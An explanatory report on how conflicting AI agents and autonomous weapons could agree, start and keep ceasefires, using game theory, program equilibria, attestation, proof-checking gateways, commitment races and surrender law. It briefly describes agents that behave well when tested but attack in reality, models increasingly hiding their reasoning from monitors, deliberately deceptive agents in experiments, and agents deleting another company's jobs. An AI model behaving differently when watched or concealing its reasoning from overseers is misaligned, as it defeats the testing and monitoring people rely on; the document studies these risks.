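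When the models could negotiate a contract that a program then enforced, their average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at every turn, could leave players worse off than having no contract. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 61% of the time with no contract, 79% with an enforced program and 46% with an ordinary-language contract. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further trades as players with enforced programs, and they usually cited the contract when they refused a trade. The models were fairly weak by late 2026 standards and each played only against a copy of itself, but the result still supports defining a ceasefire's scope by a list of prohibited operations, as B-7's offer did.

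### Outside guarantors

Every contract needs an enforcer, and the best evidence on what an enforcer adds comes from civil wars. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that negotiations resolved 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20% of civil wars. She also found that civil-war negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the two sides' original goals, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed when none did.

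Her explanation is a commitment problem. After a war between states, each side can keep its army behind its own border, but a civil war settlement normally requires at least one side to disarm. As *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* summarizes her argument, giving up weapons exposes that side to retaliation and leaves it unable to enforce the concessions it won. A guarantor can protect it during this period. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), covers every civil war fought between 1940 and 1992 and reaches much the same conclusion.

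The perfect record of guaranteed talks probably overstates how much guarantees help. Outside powers choose which agreements to guarantee, and they have good reason to prefer those that both sides already want. The settlements also come from only a fifth of civil wars, which is a small sample for concluding that guarantees always work. The findings are about settlements, whereas an ordinary ceasefire leaves both sides armed, so they may need less protection unless the terms require one side to give up something it needs to defend itself.

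A guarantee can work even if the guarantor might not act. Suppose B gets 3 by holding fire, 5 by attacking if the guarantor does nothing, and 0 by attacking if the guarantor intervenes. B is then better off holding fire as long as it thinks the guarantor is more than 40% likely to intervene. The cluster's operator could be the guarantor, suspending any agent that breaks a ceasefire. It would need the power to suspend either company's agents and a reason to use that power against a large customer.

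### Programs that can read each other

Two programs may not need an enforcer if each can read the other's code before they act. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced it in 2004. Each side submits a program that receives the other's code as input. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither side could do better by replacing its own.

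In the simplest example, a program holds fire if the opponent's code is identical to its own and attacks otherwise. If A and B both submit this program, each gets 3, even if they meet only once. If B submits any other program, A's program attacks and B gets at most 1. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the program is also unexploitable, because it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

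Requiring identical code is also very fragile. If B's developer renames a variable, the code no longer matches and A's program attacks, even though B's program would behave exactly as before. Two companies that wrote their agents separately would never have identical code. Analyzing the other program's behavior is much harder than comparing text. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, and the top three ignored it and played randomly.

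One repair is to have a program search for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will hold fire against it, and attack if it finds none. According to Duclaux and colleagues, Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of such a program find the proof and cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will hold fire. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that a proof about the output of a large neural network may be impossible to find.

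#### Simulating the opponent

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a different repair in 2019. His program holds fire with a small probability ε, whatever its opponent would do. Otherwise it simulates the opponent by running its code, and copies what the opponent does in the simulation. The ε is needed because if A and B always simulated each other, the simulations would never end.

Suppose both sides use this program with ε = 0.05. A usually simulates B, the simulated B usually simulates A, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 5% chance of holding fire without simulating its opponent, so the chain contains 20 programs on average and exceeds 100 only about 0.6% of the time. The last program holds fire, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, back up to A. Both sides therefore always hold fire, and each gets 3.

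Suppose B submits a program that always attacks. A holds fire outright 5% of the time, giving B 5. The other 95% of the time, A's simulation shows the attack and A attacks too, giving B 1. B averages 1.2, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, attacking only occasionally does not help B either, as long as ε is at most 1/3. Unlike the identical-code program, this one does not depend on how B's code is written, so B's developer can rename variables freely.

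The method relies on B's program behaving the same way in a simulation as in reality. A program that could tell the difference would hold fire while A tested it and then attack, getting 5 every time. The method also works poorly with more than two sides. With three, each program would have to simulate two others, so the number of simulations would nearly double at each step and the process might never finish.

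Sharing code also lets an opponent search it for weaknesses. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased cooperation, both in equilibrium and in a simulated population where better-scoring programs spread. So two sides may gain something by revealing only the part of their programs that handles ceasefires.

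### Language models as readers of code

Language models make it practical to analyze code that no simple program could interpret. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, or 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Newer models are probably better. The task leaves out much of what an agent considering a ceasefire needs to know, such as how a strategy responds to an accidental attack or whether it would attack in round eleven.

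Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model write programs over ten rounds, showing it the opponent's previous program each time. They told some agents simply to maximize their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it was useful. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and deceptive agents could each form a stable population, so which type prevailed depended on how common each was at the start. In a more complicated game, where players collect colored coins on a grid and hurt each other by taking the wrong ones, the agents told simply to maximize their score took over. Being able to read an opponent's code does not guarantee cooperation.

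The agents' programs examined each other's code most in the first round and much less afterward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple strategies similar to tit-for-tat. When agents meet often, a record of behavior can apparently replace much of the code reading.

In Glass, each player wrote its strategy in ordinary language instead of code. A language model read both players' strategies and applied each one to decide whether its player would share a sum of money with the other player or keep all of it. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best, ahead of "always share" and "always take." This is encouraging for agents whose policies are easier to describe than to prove things about, but the model carried out each strategy as written. In a real conflict, B could publish a peaceful strategy and follow another one.

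### Showing which program is running

Some processors can help with this through remote attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. If anyone changes the software, the fingerprint changes. A can compare the signed fingerprint with that of the program B published, and check the signature with the chip manufacturer's help. A then has good evidence that B's machine loaded that program, provided nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the chip. This gives A no evidence about what B is running on other machines.

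If the program is a neural network, the fingerprint can also cover its weights, the numbers set by training. This shows which network is running but not what it will do. A could test an exact copy in 1,000 simulated ceasefires. If the copy never attacked, A could be 95% confident that the network would attack in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. But a rate of 0.3% would still mean about three attacks in 1,000 real periods, and the network might behave differently if it recognized the test. Asking the network to explain itself is not enough either. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

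A more reliable approach is to control what the network can do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a gateway run by a third party that both sides trust. An agent must send each action through the gateway with a proof that the action complies with the contract, and the gateway checks the proof before carrying out the action. The guarantee covers even malicious agents because it does not depend on what the agent was thinking. On the shared cluster, such a gateway could reject any command from B-7 to delete Company A's jobs until the ceasefire ended.

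This is stronger than a deposit, which only makes an attack expensive. But it protects A only from attacks that go through the gateway, and only if the contract covers the right actions. If the contract banned deletion but allowed B-7 to fill the cluster's storage, B-7 could crash A's jobs that way even though the gateway enforced the contract correctly. The paper also develops the system for only one agent under one contract, but a ceasefire has to bind at least two agents.

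### Threats and commitment races

Whatever makes a promise to stop believable can also make a threat believable. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, treats credibility as important to both peace agreements and threats. In the prize contest, for example, B could put down a deposit of 20 that it loses if it settles for less than 49 of the 100 units. Accepting 48 would then leave B with 28, less than the 30 it expects from fighting. A knows that B would rather fight than accept 48, so A has to give B at least 49 or fight for an expected 50.

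Each side gets 18 more units by committing first than by committing second. If B first binds itself to demand 49, A's best reply is to accept 51. If A first binds itself to demand 69, B's best reply is to accept 31. But if both bind themselves at the same time, their demands add up to 118 and they fight, even though both would have preferred either deal to fighting.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warned that this incentive could lead agents to commit too soon, with disastrous results. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care whether their options result from someone else's past malice. B would give in to A's demand for 69 simply because 31 is better than 30. An agent that expects this has a reason to make its demand before thinking it through. If A overestimated B's costs and bound itself to demand 75, it would cause a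 fight that an hour of analysis could have prevented.

B could adopt a policy of refusing any demand that an opponent has locked in to exploit it. A would gain nothing from making such a demand if it knew of the policy beforehand. But B's policy is itself a commitment, and two agents with different ideas of what counts as exploitation could fight over it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that superintelligent AI would solve this problem, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument in April 2025. The author still thought the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

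A waiting period would help in some cases. If commitments became binding only after an hour, A and B could see that their demands added up to 118 and withdraw them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends cancellation periods for high-value agreements between agents, although it notes that they work only at human speed. Agents might also compete to withdraw last.

Whoever enforces promises to stop could also refuse to enforce threats. The cluster's operator could accept deposits that an agent forfeits if it deletes another company's jobs, but reject deposits that it forfeits if it fails to delete them. An agent could still commit itself to a threat in other ways, such as by changing its own code, but the ceasefire's enforcement system would not make its threats more credible.

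### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed another response in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022). A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one side better off. It is safe if this holds however the two sides would otherwise have played. The two sides can then accept it without settling who would have won or backed down, which they usually dispute.

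Making conflict less destructive can leave one side worse off. In the prize contest, A and B might agree to draw lots if talks fail, with 60–40 odds in A's favor, which is worth 10 more to each than fighting. If they would otherwise have settled on 55 for A and 45 for B, A would now refuse that split and insist on drawing lots, and B would expect 40 instead of 45.

A safe improvement avoids this by changing every payoff in a way that preserves each side's incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) illustrate the method in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* with a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can stand firm or back down, and both standing firm is by far the worst outcome. Before playing, the two sides bind themselves to play a substitute game and carry out whatever their agreement prescribes for each pair of choices. In the substitute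 game, each side chooses "firm" or "back down" only as a symbol.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the substitute game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stand firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first player stands firm | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second player stands firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both back down | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the substitute game is half the original plus 2.5. Because this halves every difference between payoffs, the players' incentives stay the same. In both games, a player should stand firm only if it thinks there is less than a one-in-six chance that the other will too. If the two sides play both games the same way, neither can end up worse off in the substitute game, whichever one backs down.

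The extra value comes from the second player's option to concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this on its own. If only the first player stands firm in the substitute game, the second concedes in reality and the first transfers 3 to it, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both stand firm, they choose at random, clashing in reality with probability 5/12 and otherwise both backing down. The agreement keeps some risk of a real clash because a harmless outcome would encourage both to stand firm.

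Programs may be able to build similar agreements into their code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes programs that first work out what their ordinary strategies would do. If those strategies would clash, the programs switch to an outcome better for both, provided both have this "renegotiation" feature.

Safe Pareto improvements require both sides to be bound to the substitute game before they play it, which takes the kind of enforcement the improvements are meant to make less dangerous. The sides may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, because one game can have several that favor different players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements more common but tended to make choosing between them harder.

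The substitute game also does not end the race to commit. A player that commits first to standing firm still gets 5, while the other gets 3. The first player's lead is 2 instead of 4, but it would also lose less in a clash, so committing early is as tempting as before. The benefit is that if both players commit too soon, each loses 2 instead of 9.

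## Getting every attack to stop, in software and in weapons

Suppose Company A's agent accepts B-7's offer at 13:20, and both sides intend to keep the ceasefire that starts at 14:00. Before then, B-7 has to receive the acceptance, and the order to stop has to reach every program working for either side. Someone also has to deal with attacks already under way.

### Agreeing on a moment

Computer scientists call the first difficulty the coordinated attack problem. Two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, but the enemy may capture any messenger they send. One proposes attacking at dawn. The other agrees but can't be sure that his reply arrived, so he waits for a confirmation. The first general can't be sure that the confirmation arrived either, so he waits too. *Common knowledge revisited*, a paper that traces the problem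 to Gray, reports that under any protocol that never lets one general attack alone, neither ever attacks.

The proof also applies to two sides that want to stop together. Suppose some exchange of messages leads both to stop. Its last message might be lost. The sender would not know this and would stop anyway, so the receiver would have to stop too, without having seen the message. The exchange therefore works without its last message. The same reasoning applies to each remaining message in turn, so the two sides would have to stop without communicating at all.

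Halpern and Moses (1990) explained in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that the generals can attack only if their attack is common knowledge. This means that both sides know about it, both know that both know, and so on without end. Messages that might not arrive cannot create common knowledge.

A ceasefire needs less certainty than this. In one period of the repeated game, a one-in-three chance that the other side will hold fire is enough. Suppose 10% of messages get lost. A holds fire once it has sent its acceptance, and B-7 holds fire if the acceptance arrives. The chance that B-7 will hold fire is then 90%, well above one in three, and A has a 10% chance of stopping alone. Sending six copies would cut that 10% to one in a million if the losses were independent, but a cut cable would block all six.

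If A waited for a confirmation before holding fire, B-7 would be the one at risk of stopping alone. The side that can better withstand a one-sided pause should therefore send the last message.

The two sides can also agree on a pause before any fighting starts. If two companies build their agents to hold fire every day at noon, the agents need no messages to stop together. Lost messages can also disrupt renewals. B-7's offer lapses after 24 hours unless both sides renew it, so one side could resume attacking while the other thinks the ceasefire is still in force. It would be safer for the ceasefire to continue until one side gives several hours' notice, which leaves time to repeat the notice if it gets lost.

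### Start times and late attacks

A fixed start time gives each side a chance to pass on the ceasefire order. Delegates signed the armistice that ended the fighting on the Western Front in the First World War shortly after 5 a.m. on November 11, 1918, and fighting on land was to stop at 11 a.m. The delay let the news reach the front, but it also prolonged the fighting by nearly six hours. The historian Joseph Persico estimated that about 2,700 men died that day. Some American commanders kept attacking, and an American soldier, Henry Gunther, died at 10:59 while charging German machine gunners who had reportedly tried to wave him back.

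The notice period should therefore be no longer than the slowest order needs to take effect. If it is safe, a side can also stop launching new attacks as soon as it accepts the ceasefire, and treat the start time as the deadline for ending all attacks.

In the War of 1812, British and American delegates signed a peace treaty in Ghent on December 24, 1814. British troops attacked New Orleans on January 8, before the news had crossed the Atlantic, and about 2,000 of them were killed, wounded or captured. The attack did not violate the treaty, because hostilities were to end only after both governments had ratified it, and the United States did not do so until February.

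The treaty allowed for the time news took to reach ships at sea. Off most of the North American coast, captors had to return any ship they took more than 12 days after ratification. The limit was 30 days in the Gulf of Mexico and 120 days in the most distant waters. Captors could keep ships taken within these limits, and those captures did not restart the war.

Programs need a similar but usually much shorter grace period. It should cover the difference between the two sides' clocks, the time an order takes to reach the slowest program, and the length of the longest attack. If these are 2 seconds, 30 seconds and 5 minutes, the grace period should be at least 5 minutes and 32 seconds. B-7 can reduce the number of late attacks by not starting any five-minute deletions after 13:55.

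During the grace period, each side should report its own late attacks and repair the damage, and neither should retaliate. An insincere side might use this tolerance to make one last attack without facing retaliation. The agreement should therefore excuse only attacks that began before the start time, limit the total damage it excuses, and treat any that began later as possible violations.

### What a ceasefire has to cover

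B-7 may stop sending commands and still leave much of its attack running. The table lists what else it needs to deal with.

| Part of the attack | Why it may continue | What B-7 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions in progress | Stopping halfway could corrupt A's data | Undo or safely finish the current step |
| Scheduled jobs | A timer starts them without a new command | Search every scheduler and cancel them |
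| Triggers | A program is waiting for an event, such as a server restart | Disarm the trigger |
| Sub-agents | The order to stop may not reach them | Let their permission to attack expire |
| Restored backups | An old copy of B-7 does not know about the ceasefire | Make every copy check a shared record before acting |
| Allied agents | They take orders from someone else | Include them in the agreement or tell A that it excludes them |

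Sub-agents are a growing problem. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) describe agents that break goals into subtasks, and note that delegating to agents creates increasingly complex networks. Suppose B-7 directs five sub-agents, each of those directs five more, and each of those another five, for a total of 155. If an order to stop has a 1% chance of getting lost at each step down, about four sub-agents on average will never receive it.

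Requiring fresh permission to attack is safer. If every sub-agent needs a permission from B-7 that is less than a minute old, all 155 will stop within a minute of the last permission, even if every order to stop gets lost. But an opponent could disable the sub-agents by jamming their link to B-7, so a designer who cares mainly about winning may leave this feature out.

Preparation for later attacks is harder to cover. The 1953 Korean armistice allowed both sides to replace old weapons piece for piece but not to bring in extra ones. In 1957 the United Nations Command accused North Korea of breaking this limit and said it would no longer observe it. A ban works better if violations leave traces the other side can find. For instance, A could detect B-7 scanning A's servers for weaknesses, but not B-7 using its own machines to plan an attack. Both sides should remain free to repair their defenses.

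### Recalling attacks already launched

Unlike a bomber, a ballistic missile cannot turn back after launch. Weapons that nobody can recall can at least have a time limit. A 1907 Hague convention requires floating contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them.

Malicious software has had similar features. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was set to stop spreading after a date in June 2012. WannaCry, which locked computers around the world in May 2017, checked for a web address that nobody owned. When a security researcher registered the address, without knowing what that would do, the program largely stopped spreading.

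Anyone could stop WannaCry, which was a weakness from its makers' point of view. A program that obeys only digitally signed orders would avoid this, though it would still have to contact its owner regularly. If B cannot recall an attack, it can tell A what the attack will target and how to block it, much as armies hand over maps of their minefields after a war. Sharing this information may reveal methods that B would rather keep secret.

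### Retaliation that nobody can call off

Some designers deliberately make an attack hard to stop. In 1985 the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a system that could launch the country's nuclear missiles even if an American strike had killed its leaders. Leaders could activate the system in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the military command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version but left the final step to people.

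Without such a system, leaders who feared a surprise attack would have to fire as soon as they received a warning, which might be false. The system allowed them to wait, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they died. Such a system can also deter an attack, but only if the opponent knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

Automatic retaliation can make a ceasefire more stable. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's example, the war dragged on partly because neither side believed the other's threat to fight to the end. A machine that retaliated regardless would make such a threat believable.

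Automatic retaliation can restart the war by mistake. If a system had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 31%. Giving the principal a way to cancel the retaliation would reduce this danger but weaken the threat, because an opponent might steal the cancellation code or bet that the principal would use it.

For software, a reasonable compromise is to automate only responses that people can reverse, such as cutting off B's access to A's servers. Both sides should also look for "dead man's switches," programs that act when their owner stops checking in. If A had one that deleted B's files, switching off A's agent for maintenance during the ceasefire could set it off.

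### Surrender under the laws of war

When weapons target people, individual soldiers may surrender while their side fights on. The most relevant law is in three articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

- Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy through perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to rely on the protection of the law in order to betray that trust. Pretending to surrender is one example. Ordinary deception, such as camouflage, is legal.
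- Article 40 prohibits ordering that there be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. Lawyers call this "denying quarter."
- Article 41 prohibits attacking people who are out of the fight, including anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It protects people whom the attacker recognizes as out of the fight and those whom the attacker *should* recognize.

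Article 41 also requires captors who cannot evacuate their prisoners because of unusual combat conditions to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety. A robot's inability to take prisoners therefore does not excuse killing people who surrender to it.

DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* distinguishes attempted, processed and completed surrender. A drone might recognize the attempt but still need soldiers to complete the surrender.

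### Sparrow's argument about intention

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the problem its first detailed ethical treatment in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). He argued that recognizing surrender is much harder than recognizing a soldier or a tank, because a machine has to detect what people are doing, such as dropping their weapons and leaving cover, and then infer what they mean by it.

Signals of surrender vary. A tank crew usually turns the turret backward, opens the hatches and climbs out, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Aircraft in combat have no widely accepted way to surrender. Because the two sides may understand the signals differently, Sparrow concluded that recognizing surrender means recognizing that a person intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, to communicate this, and to do so clearly enough that ignoring it would be unreasonable.

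Faked surrenders make the task harder still. If a machine spared everyone who raised their hands, soldiers could raise them whenever it came near and resume fighting when it left. Sparrow noted that even soldiers who surrender sincerely would be within their rights to take up arms again after a reasonable time if no troops arrive to take them prisoner. Such a surrender works more like a local ceasefire, because the soldiers are safe for a while but have not left the war.

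Sparrow considered several remedies and found that each had a substantial cost:

- **Human permission for every attack** would solve much of the problem, but the weapon would then depend on a communications link and on the speed of human decisions.
- **Attacking only unmanned systems or units that are firing** would greatly restrict what the weapon could do.
- **Radio beacons that signal surrender** might work for ships and tanks. Irregular fighters would probably not have them, and a soldier whose beacon broke could not surrender to a machine that looked for nothing else.
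- **Use only where surrender is easy to recognize**, such as against submarines, was the option he thought most promising.

Sparrow also distinguished weapons by how long they operate alone. A modern torpedo may travel for 40 minutes. He considered hitting a target that surrendered during that time a tragedy but not a war crime, because a person checked the target before firing. But when an underwater drone that hunts for weeks finds a ship, nobody has checked whether that ship has surrendered. Whether using such a drone amounts to denying quarter depends on whether one reads the rule as requiring attackers to preserve the enemy's chance to surrender, or only as forbidding them to remove that chance on purpose.

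#### Replies to Sparrow

One reply is that people also miss surrenders and sometimes ignore them. According to Sparrow, the roboticist Ronald Arkin holds that a machine only needs to perform as well as human soldiers actually do. Trabucco, in *Beyond the Ban*, also compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers. Sparrow answered that people already owe their enemies better than average wartime behavior, and that we might reasonably demand near-perfection from machines. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) considers the objection about surrender and concludes that autonomous weapons, despite real limitations, are a step toward less brutal war.

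A robot can also accept a surrender more readily than a soldier can, because its side may lose only a machine if the surrender turns out to be fake. The less a side would lose from a betrayal, the less evidence it needs before trusting an offer. This argument is weaker if the robot is protecting soldiers behind it.

Sparrow's point about perception is out of date. In 2015 he thought even the best computer vision could not robustly recognize objects from a moving machine. Current AI models can often identify raised hands or a white flag in ordinary video, though smoke, darkness and poor cameras still cause trouble. His point about intention has held up better, because even a clear view of someone's raised hands doesn't show what that person will do once the drone leaves.

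### Surrenders to drones and robots

Soldiers were surrendering to unmanned aircraft long before the war in Ukraine. In 1991, Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island signaled their surrender to an unarmed drone from the American battleship *Wisconsin*. The ship's crew was watching through the drone's camera.

In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin gestured for mercy to the Ukrainian drones attacking him. The Ukrainians watching the video decided to spare him and dropped a note telling him to follow a drone to their lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said it had forced Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region to surrender using only drones and ground robots. Drones then led the men to Ukrainian troops, who took them prisoner.

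In *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026), the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in June that a Russian drone had also helped a Ukrainian soldier reach Russian positions and surrender.

In the largest reported case, that autumn, Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 Russians in an operation that used armed ground robots (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*). Aircraft dropped some of the robots more than 10 kilometers behind Russian lines, and people controlled them from distant command centers. A video showed Ukrainian soldiers guarding the prisoners, some of whom described running out of food. CNN could not verify the video or Ukraine's account, and hunger may have contributed to the surrender as much as the robots did.

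People recognized the surrenders in 1991 and in Anitin's case, and people controlled the robots in the 2026 operation. These events are good evidence that soldiers can surrender to people watching through a camera, but almost none about whether a machine could recognize surrender on its own. They may also make the practice look safer than it is, since both armies have reasons to publicize successful surrenders and hide failed ones.

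Operators may have fewer chances to intervene as the machines change. Some attack drones in Ukraine can now steer themselves through the last stretch of a flight, which helps them withstand jamming but can leave the pilot unable to call off the strike. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated. Because no Ukrainian troops took part, a Russian who wanted to surrender would have had to depend on whoever or whatever was watching through the robots' cameras.

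### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. In 2018, China proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons as those that, among other criteria, cannot be stopped once started. Rules based on that definition would exclude any weapon with a working off-switch.

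The expert group drafting possible rules chose a broader definition. The December version of its *Rolling text* (2025) covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Under the draft, states should ensure that such weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" that they destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. Because of the "and/or," a weapon that nobody could call off would still meet this requirement if it later disabled itself. The draft did not mention surrender, although its general requirement to obey humanitarian law includes the rules that protect people who surrender.

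In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) went further and proposed banning autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of illegal attacks, including attacks on surrendering soldiers. The ban would avoid most of the recognition problem, though soldiers inside a tank or ship could still need to surrender to a machine.

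Governments also disagreed about whether people must be able to intervene after launch. In a United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate cited air defense, where threats may arrive within seconds. The ICRC replied that the law requires control over a weapon's effects, which does not always mean direct control of the weapon. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye also rejected any reading of the text that would require constant direct control.

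Singapore's example is a strong argument against requiring approval for each shot at an incoming missile, but a weaker one against an off-switch, because an operator who cannot judge each missile in time can still shut the system down when a ceasefire begins. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) notes that users of existing systems are often alongside them and can deactivate them if circumstances change. Deactivating a drone that has lost contact with its base is much harder.

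The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major last-minute changes, including deleting important paragraphs. Austria wanted the report to become the basis for treaty negotiations, while Russia saw no need for new restrictions.

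The November review conference did not agree to start those negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Until they agree on something binding, the existing law on surrender still applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically requires their operators to be able to call them off.

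## Keeping a ceasefire when errors and violations occur

After all attacks have stopped, either side can start again, and in the repeated game a surprise attack still benefits the attacker. If no contract or guarantor enforces the ceasefire, B's only reason to hold fire is how A would respond to an attack. That response has to be harsh enough to deter B but still leave a way back to peace, because some apparent attacks will be accidents.

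### How much retaliation is enough

The harshest rule A can follow is permanent retaliation, under which A holds fire until B attacks and then attacks in every later period. By attacking, B would get 5 once and 1 from then on, instead of 3 per period. The threat therefore deters B when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is B's one-time gain from attacking. The denominator is that gain plus the 2 that B loses in each later period. At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 to B and attacking is worth 14. An insincere B with a discount factor of 0.2 would attack, because it values restraint at 3.75 and attacking at 5.25. No threat of later fighting can stop such an opponent, so A needs to take a deposit from it or make a surprise attack less profitable.

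Deterring a patient opponent takes far less than permanent retaliation. B loses 2 in each period of mutual fighting, the same amount it gained by attacking, so *k* periods of fighting deter B when δ + δ² + … + δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 1. At δ = 0.9, the sum is 0.9 for one period, which is just too low, and 1.71 for two, which is enough. Both sides could return to restraint after those two periods.

A response can be even shorter if B does not fire back. B then gets 0 instead of 3 for one period, which offsets its gain of 2 whenever δ is at least 2/3.

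### How long a violation can stay hidden

These conditions assume that A notices an attack before the next period. Suppose instead that B can attack for *L* periods before A responds. B gets 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every later one, so permanent retaliation deters it only if

δ<sup>*L*</sup> ≥ 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, a delay of six periods is tolerable (0.9<sup>6</sup> = 0.53), but with a delay of seven (0.9<sup>7</sup> = 0.48), B would gain more from the hidden attacks than it would lose from endless fighting afterward.

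The effect of a delay depends on how many periods it spans, so an hour can be short for armies and very long for programs. If agents act once a minute and A's monitoring takes an hour to detect an attack, δ must be at least 0.989 per minute.

A can also give itself more time to respond by protecting itself. If good backups cut the gain from a hidden attack from 5 to 4 per period, the condition becomes δ<sup>*L*</sup> ≥ 1/3, and at δ = 0.9 A can take ten periods to respond instead of six. For some systems, better backups will be cheaper than faster monitoring.

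### How one mistake echoes

Suppose that neither side wants to break the ceasefire, but each occasionally attacks by accident. If they respond to any attack by retaliating permanently, the first accident starts an endless war. If each side has a 1% chance of an accidental attack per period, peace lasts about 50 periods on average.

Tit-for-tat does better, but by less than its reputation suggests. If A attacks by accident, B copies the attack in the next period, while A copies B's earlier restraint and holds fire. A then copies B's attack, and the two take turns attacking until another error either restores peace or makes things worse. *Include noise*, part of the documentation for Axelrod, a program that runs prisoner's dilemma tournaments, gives a ten-move example in which one flipped move starts the alternation and a second leaves both players attacking.

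In the long run the two sides spend a quarter of their time at peace, a quarter in mutual fighting and half taking turns. This is because one error always moves them from peace or from fighting into the alternation, and from there the next error is equally likely to lead to either. Each side's average payoff is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25,

compared with 3 without errors. Making errors rarer doesn't change this long-run average, since every error then lasts longer before another one undoes it. It does lengthen the first stretch of peace, which may be all that an impatient agent cares about.

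### Three repairs

*Generous tit-for-tat* forgives some attacks at random. If it forgives too many, attacking becomes profitable. Let *g* be the share that A forgives. If B attacks once and then holds fire, it gains 2 and loses 3 in the next period with probability 1 − *g*, so a very patient B has no reason to attack as long as 3(1 − *g*) ≥ 2. If B attacks all the time, it averages 5*g* + (1 − *g*), which must not exceed 3. The highest safe value of *g* is therefore

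min[1 − (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), (3 − 1)/(5 − 1)] = min[1/3, 1/2] = 1/3.

A can forgive up to one attack in three. If B's discount factor is 0.9, the limit drops to about one in four, because the loss comes a period later and so counts for less.

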